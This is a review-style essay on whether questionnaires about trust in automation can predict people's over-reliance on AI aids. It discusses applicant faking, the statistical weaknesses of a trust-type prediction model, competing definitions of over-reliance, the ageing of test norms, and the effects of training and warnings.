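In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 students 14 programming problems with a chatbot's recommendations, six of which were deliberately wrong. Neither general trust in AI nor need for cognition, both measured before the task, correlated significantly with how often students followed the wrong recommendations. Trust in the chatbot did correlate with it (r = .44, 95% interval about .19 to .64), but students rated that trust after the task, too late to use it for screening. The null results are weak evidence of no relationship, because a study of 50 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about .39 or higher.

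Watching people use an aid is probably a better screen than asking them about machines. In the alien-medicine experiment, the reliability of about .7 implies a correlation of roughly .54 between how often people followed poor recommendations in the first ten minutes and in the last ten. Of the fifth who followed them most often in the first half, about 46% would also be in the worst fifth in the second. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because people also differed in when they saw the recommendation. Still, an employer could learn more from ten minutes of practice with planted errors than from a questionnaire with a correlation of 0.20.

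#### Honest answers and job applicants

Almost all the evidence on belief scales comes from people with no reason to lie. Someone applying to supervise an automated system can easily guess that they should disagree with an item that calls constant monitoring a waste of time. At a company that sells AI, the same applicant might exaggerate their trust in it.

Most research on faking concerns personality tests. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, a meta-analysis by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, found that the tests consistently predicted better when little depended on the result. A review, *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, concludes that faking lowers validity but that the tests still have some predictive value. A belief scale has less predictive value to begin with. If faking halved a correlation of 0.20,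 the share of flagged people who were in the worst fifth would fall from 28% to 24%.

One countermeasure in the review is to make people choose between statements that sound equally good, though many such methods have drawbacks. Chatbots are a further problem for tests that applicants take at home. Dabdoub and Pool note in *Testing After ChatGPT* that chatbots can already produce desirable scores on both cognitive and personality tests.

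### Predicting types of trust change

Chung and Yang tried to predict which of their three types of trust a person would show. In a separate analysis of the same data, published in 2024, they tested five algorithms and preferred one that was right 73.1% of the time. Always guessing the most common type, the Bayesian decision makers, would have been right 70% of the time.

The gap amounts to about one correct prediction. The algorithms learned from 104 people and were then scored on the other 26, so 73.1% means 19 correct predictions. The researchers kept the proportions of the three types the same in both groups, so about 18 of the 26 were Bayesian decision makers, and guessing that type every time would have got about 18 right.

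They also reported an F1 score of 0.64. For each type, this score combines precision *P* (the share of people given a label who belong there) with recall *R* (the share of people who belong there and get the label):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of people of each type. Always guessing the most common type would score about 0.57. A model that labelled 25 of the 26 people Bayesian decision makers and correctly labelled the other an oscillator would score 0.64.

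The researchers wrote that the model identified 20 of the 25 disbelievers and 12 of the 14 oscillators, but those totals cover all 130 people, including the 104 it was trained on. That training group would have included about 20 disbelievers and 11 oscillators. The numbers fit a model that memorised the unusual people in its training data and identified one new one.

The later decision tree has the same problem. Its 70.0% accuracy appears to cover the full sample, because it equals 91 out of 130 and no whole number of people out of 26 gives that percentage. The tree correctly labelled 88% of the disbelievers and all the oscillators, but only 55 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers. About half the people it labelled as disbelievers or oscillators were therefore Bayesian decision makers, even though it had been trained on most of them. Chung and Yang also chose the seven characteristics because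 these differed between the types in the full sample, so even the 26 test cases influenced the model.

Only two of the seven characteristics concern machines: high expectations of automation, and the expectation that it will improve one's work. The others are extraversion, neuroticism, positive mood, intellectual curiosity and belief in traditional gender roles. An employer who used the model for hiring would reject people partly for being anxious, and would be selecting on trust ratings rather than errors. Chung and Yang suggest a gentler use, in which a reliable system gives likely disbelievers extra prompts to use it. A wrong prediction would then do little harm, but the model would first have to predict accurately for new people.

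### When following the aid is justified

A high belief score is not a fault in itself. Suppose an aid is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person working alone is right on 70. If the person always follows the aid, they make every possible commission error and still get 90 right. If their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, following it corrects 27 of their errors and makes seven of their correct answers wrong, so the aid is right in 79% of the cases where the two disagree.

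Someone who overrides the aid at every disagreement avoids all seven of those errors but ends up back at 70. Low opinions of machines can therefore reduce accuracy, particularly among people who overestimate their own performance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which such people relied too little on an accurate AI.

Researchers disagree about when reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three definitions:

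- The person accepts a larger share of suggestions than the share the aid gets right.
- The person accepts wrong suggestions more often than right ones.
- The person accepts wrong suggestions, when they would have been right alone, more often than right suggestions when they started out wrong.

Someone who always follows the aid is over-reliant by the first definition, because 100% is more than 90%, but not by the other two. Oddly, someone who rejected a tenth of the suggestions at random would not be over-reliant by the first definition, but would get only 82 cases right.

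Following the aid every time is sometimes the wrong policy. Someone hired to catch the aid's mistakes adds nothing by agreeing with all of them. Overriding the aid at every disagreement prevents seven wrong acceptances and causes 27 wrong rejections, which is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does about four times as much harm as a wrong rejection. And people who can tell when the aid is likely to be wrong can do better than either they or the aid would alone. A belief score doesn't measure the aid's accuracy, the person's skill or the harm a mistake does, so it cannot show whether that person relies on the aid too much.

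### How the norms age

An employer needs norms, the scores of a comparable group, to judge whether a score is high. The scale in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* gave fairly stable scores over about a year, but the second measurement was in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. Retest correlations also show only whether people keep the same relative positions. If everybody's score rose by half a standard deviation, the correlation could be perfect, but a cut-off set to flag 20% of people would flag 37%.

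In *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, Radley points out that the students who provided the original norms for the Complacency Potential Rating Scale had much less experience of computers than students do now. Radley rewrote the items for 99 undergraduates. One new item states that skimming an online article for a keyword is more reliable than a computer search. People who correctly disagree are scored as more favourable to automation.

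The same could happen to broader items. When machines are worse than people at most tasks, agreeing that machines are more accurate suggests a bias. Once machines are better at many tasks, agreeing may only suggest that someone knows how well they perform, and people who still disagree may be mistaken. The relation between scores and errors could then weaken or reverse even if the wording stayed the same. Familiarity with technology does not seem to explain much of the variation in scores so far. Radley compared frequent and infrequent users of six technologies on four subscales, and only two of the 24 differences were significant, both for the same technology.

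*When should a test be updated or revised?* (2021), by the test publisher PAR, cites professional standards that call for revising a test after significant changes in its subject. New norms for these scales would fix the cut-off but not the change in meaning. Researchers can address that change by asking people to estimate how often a particular aid is right and comparing their estimates with its actual accuracy. In the X-ray experiment by Rieger and colleagues, people underestimated the advice, so many would have been more accurate if they had believed in it more.

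### Training and warnings

Nobody appears to have tested training matched to people's belief scores. The closest evidence is the luggage-screening experiment in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, where explaining the aid's errors differently closed the gap between people with high and low expectations. This suggests teaching users which conditions make an aid fail, such as poor images or unusual cases, but it gives no reason to teach only people with high scores.

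General education about AI may not reduce reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision before and after talking to an AI. Those with higher AI literacy relied on it slightly more (standardised coefficient .18), as did those who trusted its competence more (.21). The study measured reliance, not errors, so the more literate people may have had good reason to rely on the AI. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites evidence that changes in attitude and later behaviour may be unrelated, so a lower belief score after training does not prove that the training worked.

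Blanket warnings have a different weakness. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still missed events when it did. If a warning does make people more cautious, they may become just as cautious about right advice as about wrong advice. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and a warning cuts the share of advice people follow, both right and wrong, from 95% to 85%. In 100 cases, they will accept one fewer wrong answer and reject nine more right ones. Warnings about specific weaknesses should do better, because people then know where to look.

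To justify matching training to scores, researchers would have to show that the training helps high scorers more than low scorers. Experiments on need for cognition have not clearly established such a difference either. Researchers could test this by training a random half of the people at each level of belief, then scoring responses to right and wrong advice separately. Even if belief correlated at 0.20 with commission errors in the untrained half and training removed the relation, the study would need about 770 people.

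Individual feedback may be more practical. After the programming task, students rated how readily they had accepted the chatbot's suggestions. These ratings correlated at .36 with how often they had followed wrong suggestions. Pitts and colleagues think training could build on this partial self-awareness. A trainer could plant errors in a practice session, ask people how many they think they accepted, and then show them the ones they missed.
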